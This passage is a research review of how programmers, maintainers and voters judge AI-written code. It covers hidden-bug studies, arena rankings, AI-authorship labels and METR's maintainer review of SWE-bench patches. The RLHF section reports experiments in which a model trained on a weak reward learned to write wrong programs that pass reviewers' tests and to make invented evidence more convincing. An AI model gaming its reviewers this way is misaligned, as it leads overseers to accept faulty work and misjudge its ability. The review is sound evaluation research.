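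People who can run code still have to choose what to run. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built short Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers seeded the agent's code with a bug that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

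Participants fixed the bug in 28 of 71 cases. In another four they noticed it but could not fix it, and in the remaining 39 (55%) they apparently never noticed it. That is close to the 51% in the postcondition study, but the agreement is partly luck, since the share who fixed the bug ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Confidence again did not indicate whether the code was correct. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed in faulty code.

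In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests, so laziness explains little of why they accepted wrong code. In 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the seeded bug ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the bug, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. As with `common`, the test is easy to write once someone has thought of it.

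In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the bug but didn't realize what the output meant. To catch a bug this way, the reader also needs to know the correct output and compare it with what the program printed.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. In the second half of the session they fixed 51% of the bugs, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. They didn't check any more often than before, but more of their checks targeted something the task required. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

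Success may also make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily be noise. If the effect is real, the false acceptance rate rises as models improve, because people see fewer failures to keep them alert.

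Unlike the postcondition study, this one found that skill mattered. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the bugs, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and nobody was over 35. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The two studies' results may differ because these tasks favored people who could devise and run a good test, while the survey tested only reading. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test that explanation.

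### Longer programs and professional reviewers

The functions in both experiments were short, and many participants were students or early in their careers. Studies with more experienced people or longer code each have other limitations.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on expertise. Its 29 developers had a median of ten years' programming experience and reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, which they could run and test. Without AI help, they found a median of 50% of the seeded problems, and years of experience had no significant effect. However, people wrote these programs, and most of the seeded problems concerned structure or documentation rather than bugs. The result suggests that professionals reviewing longer code also miss about half of the problems researchers plant, but it doesn't show that they accept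 half of all wrong code.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares how well human and AI reviewers catch bugs inserted into model-written code. The human reviewers were contractors of the kind who worked on ChatGPT. They were experienced in Python and took a median of 50 minutes per task, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI reviewers did. The paper attributes this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of the subject matter and the difficulty of the tasks. It also cautions that the contractors don't represent the best that people can do. A maintainer reviewing a change to a familiar project would have fewer gaps in knowledge.

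Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners, with an average of seven years in industry, review files of about 77 lines. The experiment did not measure how well they found faults, but practitioners like these would be the right sort of participants for a better test.

None of these studies had senior engineers review long, model-written changes and then counted both the wrong code they accepted and the correct code they rejected. The experiments with seeded bugs broadly support the finding that people miss about half of the plausible errors, but they give no figure for how often people reject correct code. That rate matters most for rating a strong model, and the 26% estimate for it still comes from one survey about postconditions.

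## How explanations and training for approval raise ratings

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose or planted the mistakes that people had to find. Engineers at work encounter whatever mistakes a model makes, and those depend partly on how its developer trained it. If the training rewards outputs that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

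### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a model on people's opinions of its output. People rate a sample of outputs, usually by picking the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would be too expensive. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model over many rounds to raise the scores its outputs get from the reward model.

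In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what the developer wants, such as correct code, from what people approve of when they have limited time. Training directly raises only a third quantity, the reward model's prediction of that approval. This does little harm on problems the language model can solve, because people usually approve of correct programs. But when it can't solve a problem, a wrong program earns more reward if it looks right, so training favours wrong programs that look right.

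In an invented example, a model gets 40 of 100 tasks right. Reviewers accept all 40 correct programs, plus 20 of the 60 wrong ones because the mistakes in those 20 are hard to see. Their false acceptance rate is 33%. Training then makes 15 more of the wrong programs look right without fixing them. Reviewers now accept 75 programs instead of 60, and their false acceptance rate rises to 58%, although they are exactly as careful as before and the model is no better. They used to overrate the model by 20 percentage points and now overrate it by 35.

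The false acceptance rate can also rise because the model has improved. If training had fixed the 40 obvious failures, the model would get 80 tasks right, and reviewers would accept all 20 of its remaining mistakes. The false acceptance rate would be 100%, but reviewers would still overrate the model by 20 points, the same as at the start. So a higher rate doesn't show that a model has become more misleading unless the comparison covers only tasks it failed both before and after training.

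### Ten students and a small model

Wen and colleagues tested this on programming in September 2024. Their small model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, the ones most of its earlier attempts had passed.

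Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned more for being right, especially if they were confident.

After the model was trained for approval, the students approved 14.3 points more of its programs, though the share that was correct barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness was flat, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On problems that both versions of the model had failed, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Because this count covers only those problems, the rise cannot be explained by training having fixed the obvious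 failures and left the subtle ones.

The students worked at least as hard on the programs written after training. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors on these programs, though with so few people the increase is only just significant (p = 0.049). They gave most of the additional wrong programs they accepted a confidence of 75%, so they had some doubts.

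The code itself had changed in ways that explain the result:

- Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of them. In one case the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in APPS. The earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the APPS tests and was easier to catch.
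- Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Students who couldn't follow the logic fell back on testing, which was the check that the model had learned to pass.
- The model made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only when its code passed all the tests. Its correctness improved, false acceptances rose much less, and the students' confidence matched their accuracy better. So the problem came from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

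### How far the result reaches

The reward in the programming task came from two tests, not directly from anyone's approval. It was a fair stand-in for these evaluators' approval, since it correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as well as their verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But the researchers had modelled the reward on these evaluators' habits. The experiment shows that a model can learn to get past one way of checking code. A maintainer who reads a patch for its effect on the rest of the project checks it differently, and a model trained on two easy tests would not have been trained to get past that kind of review.

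The training setup has also drawn criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut off the ends of about a third of the programming problems, so the model sometimes trained on tasks it could not fully read. The code also limited each program to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tight limit could encourage dense code that is harder to read, regardless of the reward. They thought these flaws might explain part of the programming result, but would have been somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of it.

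The original team replied that such truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration of what can happen, but a weaker one of the paper's description of its methods as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the students' evaluations or retrain the programming model, so the programming figures still come from one small model and ten people.

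How these findings apply to current models depends on the quality of the tests from which those models largely learn to code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes passing tests as a dominant reward signal in reinforcement learning for code. Training against thorough tests resembles the version that had to pass every test, whose mistakes misled the students far less. Training against weak tests, such as some of SWE-bench's, resembles the two-test reward. It could teach a model to make mistakes that get past both the automated grader and a reviewer who runs similar checks, even if nobody rewarded the model for pleasing people.

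### When the model explains itself

Models usually explain the code they deliver, so readers judge the explanation as well. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of its answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answers overall but chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time, partly because its answers were thorough and well phrased. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. The error rates come from an old model, but the findings about how programmers judge answers may hold for longer.

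A good explanation could help reviewers by showing them what to check. There is little evidence for this so far. In the postcondition study by Kaufman and colleagues, even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and vague ones made them more confident.

The other half of Wen and colleagues' study shows what can happen when training rewards the explanation. The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. After the model was trained with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the inventions were more convincing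 and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

Chandna and colleagues criticise this half most. During training, the reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in nearly nine in ten cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and then gave an argument for it. Its arguments can't have been the reason for its choices, because the choices hardly depended on the questions.

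They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward and correctness rose together. It isn't clear which change mattered most, because they made several at once and the conflict between reward and correctness disappeared even when they put the truncated passages back. Accuracy clearly depended on the full passages, since it stayed close to chance without them.

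The rerun undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It also clarifies the danger, which is that a judge who sees the argument without the evidence can only reward persuasiveness. An engineer who approves a patch after reading the agent's summary, without opening the files, is in much the same position as that reward model.

Some models display their reasoning before they answer, and this is often the most convincing part of the output. Unlike a justification added afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it did. A claim such as "this fixes the crash on an empty list" is useful because the reader can test it by running the code on an empty list, however the model arrived at it.

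Poor explanations can also make people underrate a model. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model, rewarding it only for choosing the right answer. It got more answers right, but the training had not improved its arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Their approval rose only slightly or fell. A coding model that fixes bugs well but explains its fixes badly might be underrated for the same reason.

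### What people vote for when they compare code

Sites that ask people to choose between two models' answers turn approval into a public ranking. The usual method assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

*e*^β*i* / (*e*^β*i* + *e*^β*j*)

and finds the ratings β that best fit the votes. A model expected to win 60% of its comparisons with another gets a rating about 0.4 higher. That gap is the same whether both models are usually right or usually wrong, because a vote for one answer over another doesn't record whether either of them works.

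Copilot Arena (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a VS Code extension that collects votes while people program. It suggests two ways of continuing the user's code and records a vote only if the user accepts one. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. They were unpaid volunteers who got free access to good models, and they were working on their own code, so they knew what they needed. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is enough time to see which completion fits but hardly enough to find a subtle bug.

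The resulting ranking had almost no relation to the models' ranking on three test-based benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It agreed better with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena (0.62). These correlations are rough because they cover at most ten models. Chi and colleagues attribute the mismatch with the benchmarks mainly to the tasks, since only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena resembled the algorithm problems typical of benchmarks. If that is right, the users may have judged the code well, but on different tasks from those in the benchmarks.

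In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let voters run and edit the code and use the finished program, arguing that people often misjudge long code by reading it. Their ranking uses 4,731 votes from conversations in which someone had run the code. The voters were members of the public at more than 500 internet addresses, plus 15 volunteers with programming expertise. Many of the tasks produced visual output, such as a web page, a game or a diagram. Voters could also mark both answers as bad, but this counted as a tie in the ranking, the same as if both had been good.

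Zhuo and colleagues did not compare these voters with people who only read the code. Their evidence that running it matters comes from AI judges, most of which agreed with the voters more often when they could see the results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Part of that gain may have come from seeing what the voters saw rather than from getting better at telling whether the code was correct. Running a program also reveals only what it does on the inputs somebody tries, as the experiments with hidden bugs showed.

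The coding section of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is by far the largest collection of votes, with more than 800,000. To find out what voters reward, Zhong and colleagues measured how often code from 31 models passed tests and how often the models followed an added instruction about style or structure, such as a maximum line length. A combination of the two scores matched the models' LMArena ratings better than either score alone. For everyday programming tasks, instruction-following was the better single predictor by one measure of correlation, while for contest problems test results were better.

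If researchers choose a mixture's weights afterwards, the mixture can never do worse than its better component, so only the size of the improvement counts as evidence. Zhong and colleagues report a clear margin. However, they compare whole models, and the voters had not given these particular instructions. Models that obey line limits may have other qualities that people like.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, looked at individual choices instead. They took about 500 choices from each of three settings (completions, requested edits and chat), used an AI model to mark how the two options differed, and estimated how much each difference affected the choices of the developers and of 13 AI judges. In completions and edits, developers gave more weight than the AI judges to explicit, clear code. In chat, developers preferred shorter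 explanations while the AI judges preferred longer ones, and developers gave more weight to details specific to their problem. A longer explanation therefore doesn't automatically make developers prefer an answer, and it may sway an AI judge more easily. The study measured preferences and did not test whether long explanations hide mistakes better than short ones.

Other people don't always share a voter's preference. On 30 examples from each setting, the majority choice among annotators matched the original user's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators not knowing what the code was for, and some is probably taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to rate their preferences within about 3,000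 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. AI models that rated the same pairs gave more extreme scores than the experts did. On a comparison site, a vote from an engineer who mildly prefers one style counts as much as a vote from somebody who saw the other program crash.

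## What happens when reviewers are told that AI wrote the code

At work, reviewers often know who wrote a change before reading it, because the pull request shows the author's name and may carry a provenance label, which states whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Researchers measure the effect of these labels by showing people the same code under different labels, so that any difference in the ratings comes from the label. Such a difference isn't necessarily a bias, because who wrote the code can be evidence of how good it is.

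### Lower ratings for the author, but not clearly for the code

One of the largest experiments took place at a Chinese technology company that had installed an AI coding assistant on every work computer. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) showed 1,026 engineers a short piece of Python and described its author as a man or a woman who either had or had not used AI. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the author had used AI. The average fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). That is a standardised difference (*d*) of −0.31, or about a third of the typical spread in the ratings.

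Press accounts disagree about whether the engineers also thought less of the code. According to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025), they rated the code 9% worse. But Çıtak reports separate ratings for the quality of the work, which averaged 7.02 and 6.90 in the two conditions and did not differ significantly (p = 0.265). Competence ratings fell by 0.62 points from 6.80, or about 9%, so LeadDev probably attached the number to the wrong rating.

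The experiment doesn't rule out that the label affected opinions of the code. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the label could have lowered the quality ratings by up to a third of a point. Even that would be only about half of the fall in the competence ratings.

The penalty came from engineers who had not adopted the AI assistant themselves. The competence ratings they gave fell by 0.90 points (*d* = −0.46), while adopters' ratings hardly changed (*d* = −0.02). The engineers had chosen whether to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that using AI reduces the prejudice. Those with a low opinion of AI were probably less likely to try it and more likely to mark down people who did.

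Reviewers can reasonably think less of an author who used AI, even if the code is just as good, because good code is weaker evidence of skill when the author wrote less than half of it. When AI had helped, participants credited male authors with about 40% of the work and female authors with 35%. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, similarly told LeadDev that he would think more highly of a colleague who found an elegant proof alone than of one who got it from a model.

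That argument doesn't justify the difference between men and women. Using AI cost women 0.83 points and men 0.41, for identical code and an identical statement about AI. Differences in how much of the work participants credited to the author did not explain the gap. (In an interview for HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, Gai said that men paid no penalty at all, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.41 points.)

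### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) challenges this result most directly. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four code changes, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three changes each contained two to four deliberately planted bugs. The fourth, a tic-tac-toe program that an AI had written for the study, contained none.

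Each change had a fictional author, either a Level 1 engineer (a junior grade) or a Principal engineer (a very senior one). The commit message, a short note describing the change, ended with a sentence stating whether AI had assisted with the code. Every participant saw all four combinations of seniority and AI use, and the researchers randomly assigned the code to the authors. Participants then rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence and laziness.

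The AI label had an estimated effect of −0.034 standard deviations on competence ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. The data are compatible with a small penalty, no effect or a slight advantage, but not with a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found, which Butler and colleagues put at about −0.28 on this scale. The label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code either. On the three changes with seeded bugs, the estimate was +0.019.

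The main weakness is that nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the AI label. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 optional comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But people who missed the label would dilute any effect on those who saw it. If half the participants noticed it and the others were unaffected, the largest penalty within the confidence interval doubles to 0.26, still just below the 0.28 found in China. If only 40% noticed, it rises to about 0.33, and the experiment no longer rules out a penalty of 0.28.

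Butler and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing penalty. The first is that AI use was normal among the participants. Nearly 98% used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 81% used it in code review. This fits the absence of a penalty among adopters at the Chinese company. The second is that the label described AI as a tool and left a named person responsible for the code. An engineer who doesn't mind a colleague using AI might still be wary of a change that an agent wrote and submitted on its own.

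Both explanations are plausible, but the two experiments also differed in company, country, date and design. At Microsoft, participants saw code written with and without AI help side by side, which may have led some to guess the experiment's purpose and avoid penalising AI use. Evidence from other fields also suggests that familiarity doesn't remove the penalty entirely. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The effect was weaker but still present among evaluators who favoured technology.

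### Junior authors get lower ratings for the same code

Seniority did affect the ratings at Microsoft. Participants rated the same code 0.148 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a Principal engineer rather than a Level 1 engineer, and rated the engineer's competence 0.178 higher. They judged the junior authors' code to be lower in quality, less readable and less secure. The effect was about as strong among senior reviewers as among junior ones, so it doesn't seem to come from reviewers favouring their own rank.

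It would be wrong to conclude that engineers care more about seniority than about AI use, because the two labels were not equally visible. The author's title stayed at the top of the screen, and the first question after each review was about the author's level. The AI label was one sentence in the commit message, and no question drew attention to it. (The question about level was a poor test of attention, too. Only 48% of the answers matched the title on the screen, apparently because many people answered with the level they thought the code deserved.)

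The effect was also limited to ratings, as neither label changed how many comments reviewers wrote or whether they would recommend hiring the author. To see how much the bias matters in practice, Butler and colleagues compared it with an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, where senior authors were much less likely than junior ones to meet strong resistance. They estimate that bias in judging identical code could account for about a third of that difference. They treat this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it equates ratings in an experiment with resistance in real reviews.

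### When reviewers must accept or reject

Ratings don't show whether a label leads reviewers to accept more wrong code or reject more correct code. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 participants. Each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, like those a reviewer on GitHub can accept with one click. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

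The label had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted correct revisions or rejected incorrect ones. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but there was no good evidence that this depended on the label.

This result makes a very large label effect unlikely, but a modest one could still have gone unnoticed. If the groups were of equal size, about 96 people saw each combination of label and correctness, and a comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. If the label led reviewers to reject even five or ten percentage points more of a strong model's correct code, they would noticeably underrate the model.

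Huang and colleagues (2020) did find an effect on acceptance. They had 37 students review pull requests labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted those labeled as the machine's less often. Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as small. The supposed machine was an automatic repair tool from before the era of language models, working without a human author, so the students had less reason to trust it than a reviewer has to trust a current agent.

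Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students to check and repair code from a language model, told only some of them where it came from, and recorded their eye movements and actions in the editor. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students who knew the source inspected and repaired the code differently, put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. These students were told the true source, whereas most of the other experiments labelled code regardless of who had written it. The study is some evidence that accurate information about the source can help, though 28 students are too few to say how much.

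In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 32 practitioners also looked longer at code with an AI label, by up to 60% when it was complex. Yet 20 of them said they applied the same criteria with and without the label. Reviewers can check the same things more slowly, so asking about their criteria may not reveal how a label changes their behaviour. The extra time also doesn't prove that they reviewed the code better.

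### What reviewers say they do

When asked directly, reviewers describe a much bigger difference than most of the experiments found. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI. 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-authored changes less, 24.3% said they trusted both equally, and 10.9% said they trusted the AI-authored changes more.

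| Answer | Human-authored changes | AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what settles approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| My own reasoning about critical cases is usually what settles approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block a change if I can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
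| I rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents reported using different methods to check difficult logic in AI-authored changes, but not more of them (2.90 on average, against 3.03). They relied less on explanations and more on running or inspecting tests, yet they accepted tests less often as sufficient grounds for approval. These answers are consistent if respondents suspect that an agent's own tests miss the same cases as its code.

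A second survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked about changes that had already passed automated checks. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation than human ones. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher, compared with 81 and 39 for added tests. Passing tests may be less reassuring for a refactor because they show only that the tested behaviour stayed the same, and the reviewer has to trust the author about the rest.

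These surveys probably exaggerate the effect of the label. Both asked respondents about human-written changes first and AI-written ones second, an order that encourages people to describe a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls its gaps upper bounds on the effect of authorship, partly because the second question also asked about additional human explanation. Reviewers who think of a typical AI pull request may also picture a sprawling change from a stranger, whereas in the experiments the code was the same under both labels.

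The surveys may also capture concerns about ownership that the experiments leave out. In the Microsoft experiment, a human author remained responsible for the code, and nobody had to merge or maintain it. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of respondents cited unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes. Technical reasons were about equally common for both. For example, 46.9% cited missing or weak tests for AI-written changes, and 47.7% did for human-written ones.

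Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller drop in trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and only borderline significant. This counts somewhat against the idea that the drop will disappear as AI becomes normal. However, reviewing other people's AI-written changes differs from using AI for one's own work, which most engineers at Microsoft had done.

### Bias and reasonable caution

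Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer knows from experience that 90% of a colleague's changes are correct, compared with 70% of an agent's. Suppose also that a quick read passes every correct change and half of the wrong ones. A change that passes is then about 95% likely to be correct if it came from the colleague and about 82% if it came from the agent. The reviewer would be wrong to trust the two equally, even if the changes were identical.

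A thorough check should nearly eliminate the difference. If it lets through only one wrong change in fifty, the probabilities after passing are 99.8% and 99.2%. A reviewer who still trusts the agent's change much less after such a check is giving the label too much weight. Labels also shouldn't affect judgements that depend only on the text itself. Participants at Microsoft were biased when they called the same text less readable because a junior engineer had supposedly written it, since readability doesn't depend on the author's rank. Their lower security ratings are easier to defend, because a reviewer can't see every vulnerability and an author's experience is some evidence about the ones the reviewer misses.

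Lower initial trust is reasonable only if it matches the error rates of the changes a reviewer receives. None of these studies compared reviewers' trust with error rates, so we can't tell from them whether the 64.9% were biased or right. The answer can also change quickly. If an agent's changes to a project become more reliable than the average human contributor's, the label should raise a reviewer's initial trust, and someone who keeps last year's estimate will underrate the agent even without any prejudice against AI.

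Some reasons for caution don't depend on how often AI-written code is wrong. Asking who will explain and maintain a change is sensible even if the change is certainly correct, because the project's developers will have to work with it after it is merged. A reviewer who rejects an agent's patch because nobody has taken responsibility for it hasn't necessarily underrated the code.

Labeling code as AI-written can make reviewers more suspicious or more careful, and the two affect a model's rating differently. A suspicious reviewer demands more before accepting any code, which lowers the false acceptance rate *a* but raises the false rejection rate *r*. A careful reviewer checks the code better, as Tang and colleagues' students seem to have done, and can lower both rates. The figures below are invented and start from the same engineer as the first table in this report.

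| Response to the AI label | *a* | *r* | Rating of a model that is right 50% of the time | Rating of a model that is right 90% of the time | Wrong verdicts on the 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 65% | 85% | 13% |
| More suspicious | 30% | 20% | 55% | 75% | 21% |
| More careful | 30% | 5% | 62.5% | 88.5% | 7.5% |

Suspicion makes the engineer's rating of the weaker model more accurate, although the engineer is wrong about its code as often as before (25% of the time). For the stronger model, suspicion makes both the rating and the individual verdicts less accurate. Hiding the AI label would prevent this suspicion but also remove a reason to check the code more carefully.

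## When code passes the tests and maintainers still reject it

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked whether patches that pass a benchmark's tests are good enough for the projects they are meant for. It didn't tell reviewers who wrote each patch, so an "AI" or "human" label couldn't sway their verdicts.

### Four maintainers and 343 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones. The AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had merged the human-written patches to resolve issues in the benchmark.

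The automated grader had passed 265 of the AI-written patches and failed the other 31. METR used those 31 to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and assumed that maintainers would reject every other patch that had failed.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from when each issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but did not know which ones, or that the projects had already merged those patches. METR acknowledges that this blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a merged patch, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. Maintainers also saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

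On average, models scored 34.9 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the grader did. Maintainers had also rejected many of the human patches, so METR adjusted for that, and the gap fell to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). The two gaps imply that the average model passed the grader on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%. So maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the AI patches that had passed every test, compared with two in three of the human patches.

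METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length, but METR is confident that the grader overstates the horizon by a lot.

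### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. The last objection can be fair even if the patch works perfectly. A maintainer who raises either of the first two is saying that the patch doesn't work, even though it passed every test. If the maintainer is right, the tests were too weak, a problem *SWE-ABS* found in one in five accepted patches.

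Maintainers' objections changed from one model to the next. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more functional faults in those of its patches that had passed the tests. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

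An engineer who tried Claude Opus 4 after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saw little improvement would therefore have underrated the new model's ability to write working code, as measured by the benchmark, but would have been about right on how much of its code maintainers would merge.

The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the standard error is 5.5. If only models that were the best available at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

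Some complaints about quality may reflect a maintainer's preference for their own solution. The human-written patches partly control for this, since a maintainer could dislike those for the same reason.

### Adjusting for rejected human patches

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR didn't adjust the grader's scores, because every human patch passed the tests.

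The adjustment makes sense if maintainers are noisy judges. It counts every rejected human patch as a false rejection, so *r* is 32%, and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, so *a* is zero. If *p* is the share of patches that are really good enough to merge, maintainers accept (1 − *r*)*p* of all patches, and dividing that by 0.68 gives *p*.

Either assumption could be wrong, so the table applies other values of *a* and *r* to the AI patches that passed the tests. Maintainers accepted about 40% of those patches.

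| Assumption about the maintainers | Test-passing AI patches that are good enough |
|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | 40% |
| They reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones (METR's adjustment) | 58% |
| They reject 32% of good patches and accept 10% of bad ones | 51% |
| They reject 45% of good AI patches and accept no bad ones | 72% |

After METR's adjustment, about 42% of these patches fall below the standard, a share METR describes as roughly half. The true share is higher if maintainers let some bad patches through, or if some of the human patches deserved rejection, for example because the project has become stricter since it merged them. It is lower if maintainers recognised some human patches and accepted them with less scrutiny, or if they are quicker to reject sound code in an unfamiliar style.

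The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but across that range the adjusted gap would still be between about 16 and 30 points.

### How much experts disagree

The 68% makes experts seem further apart than they were, because most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%.

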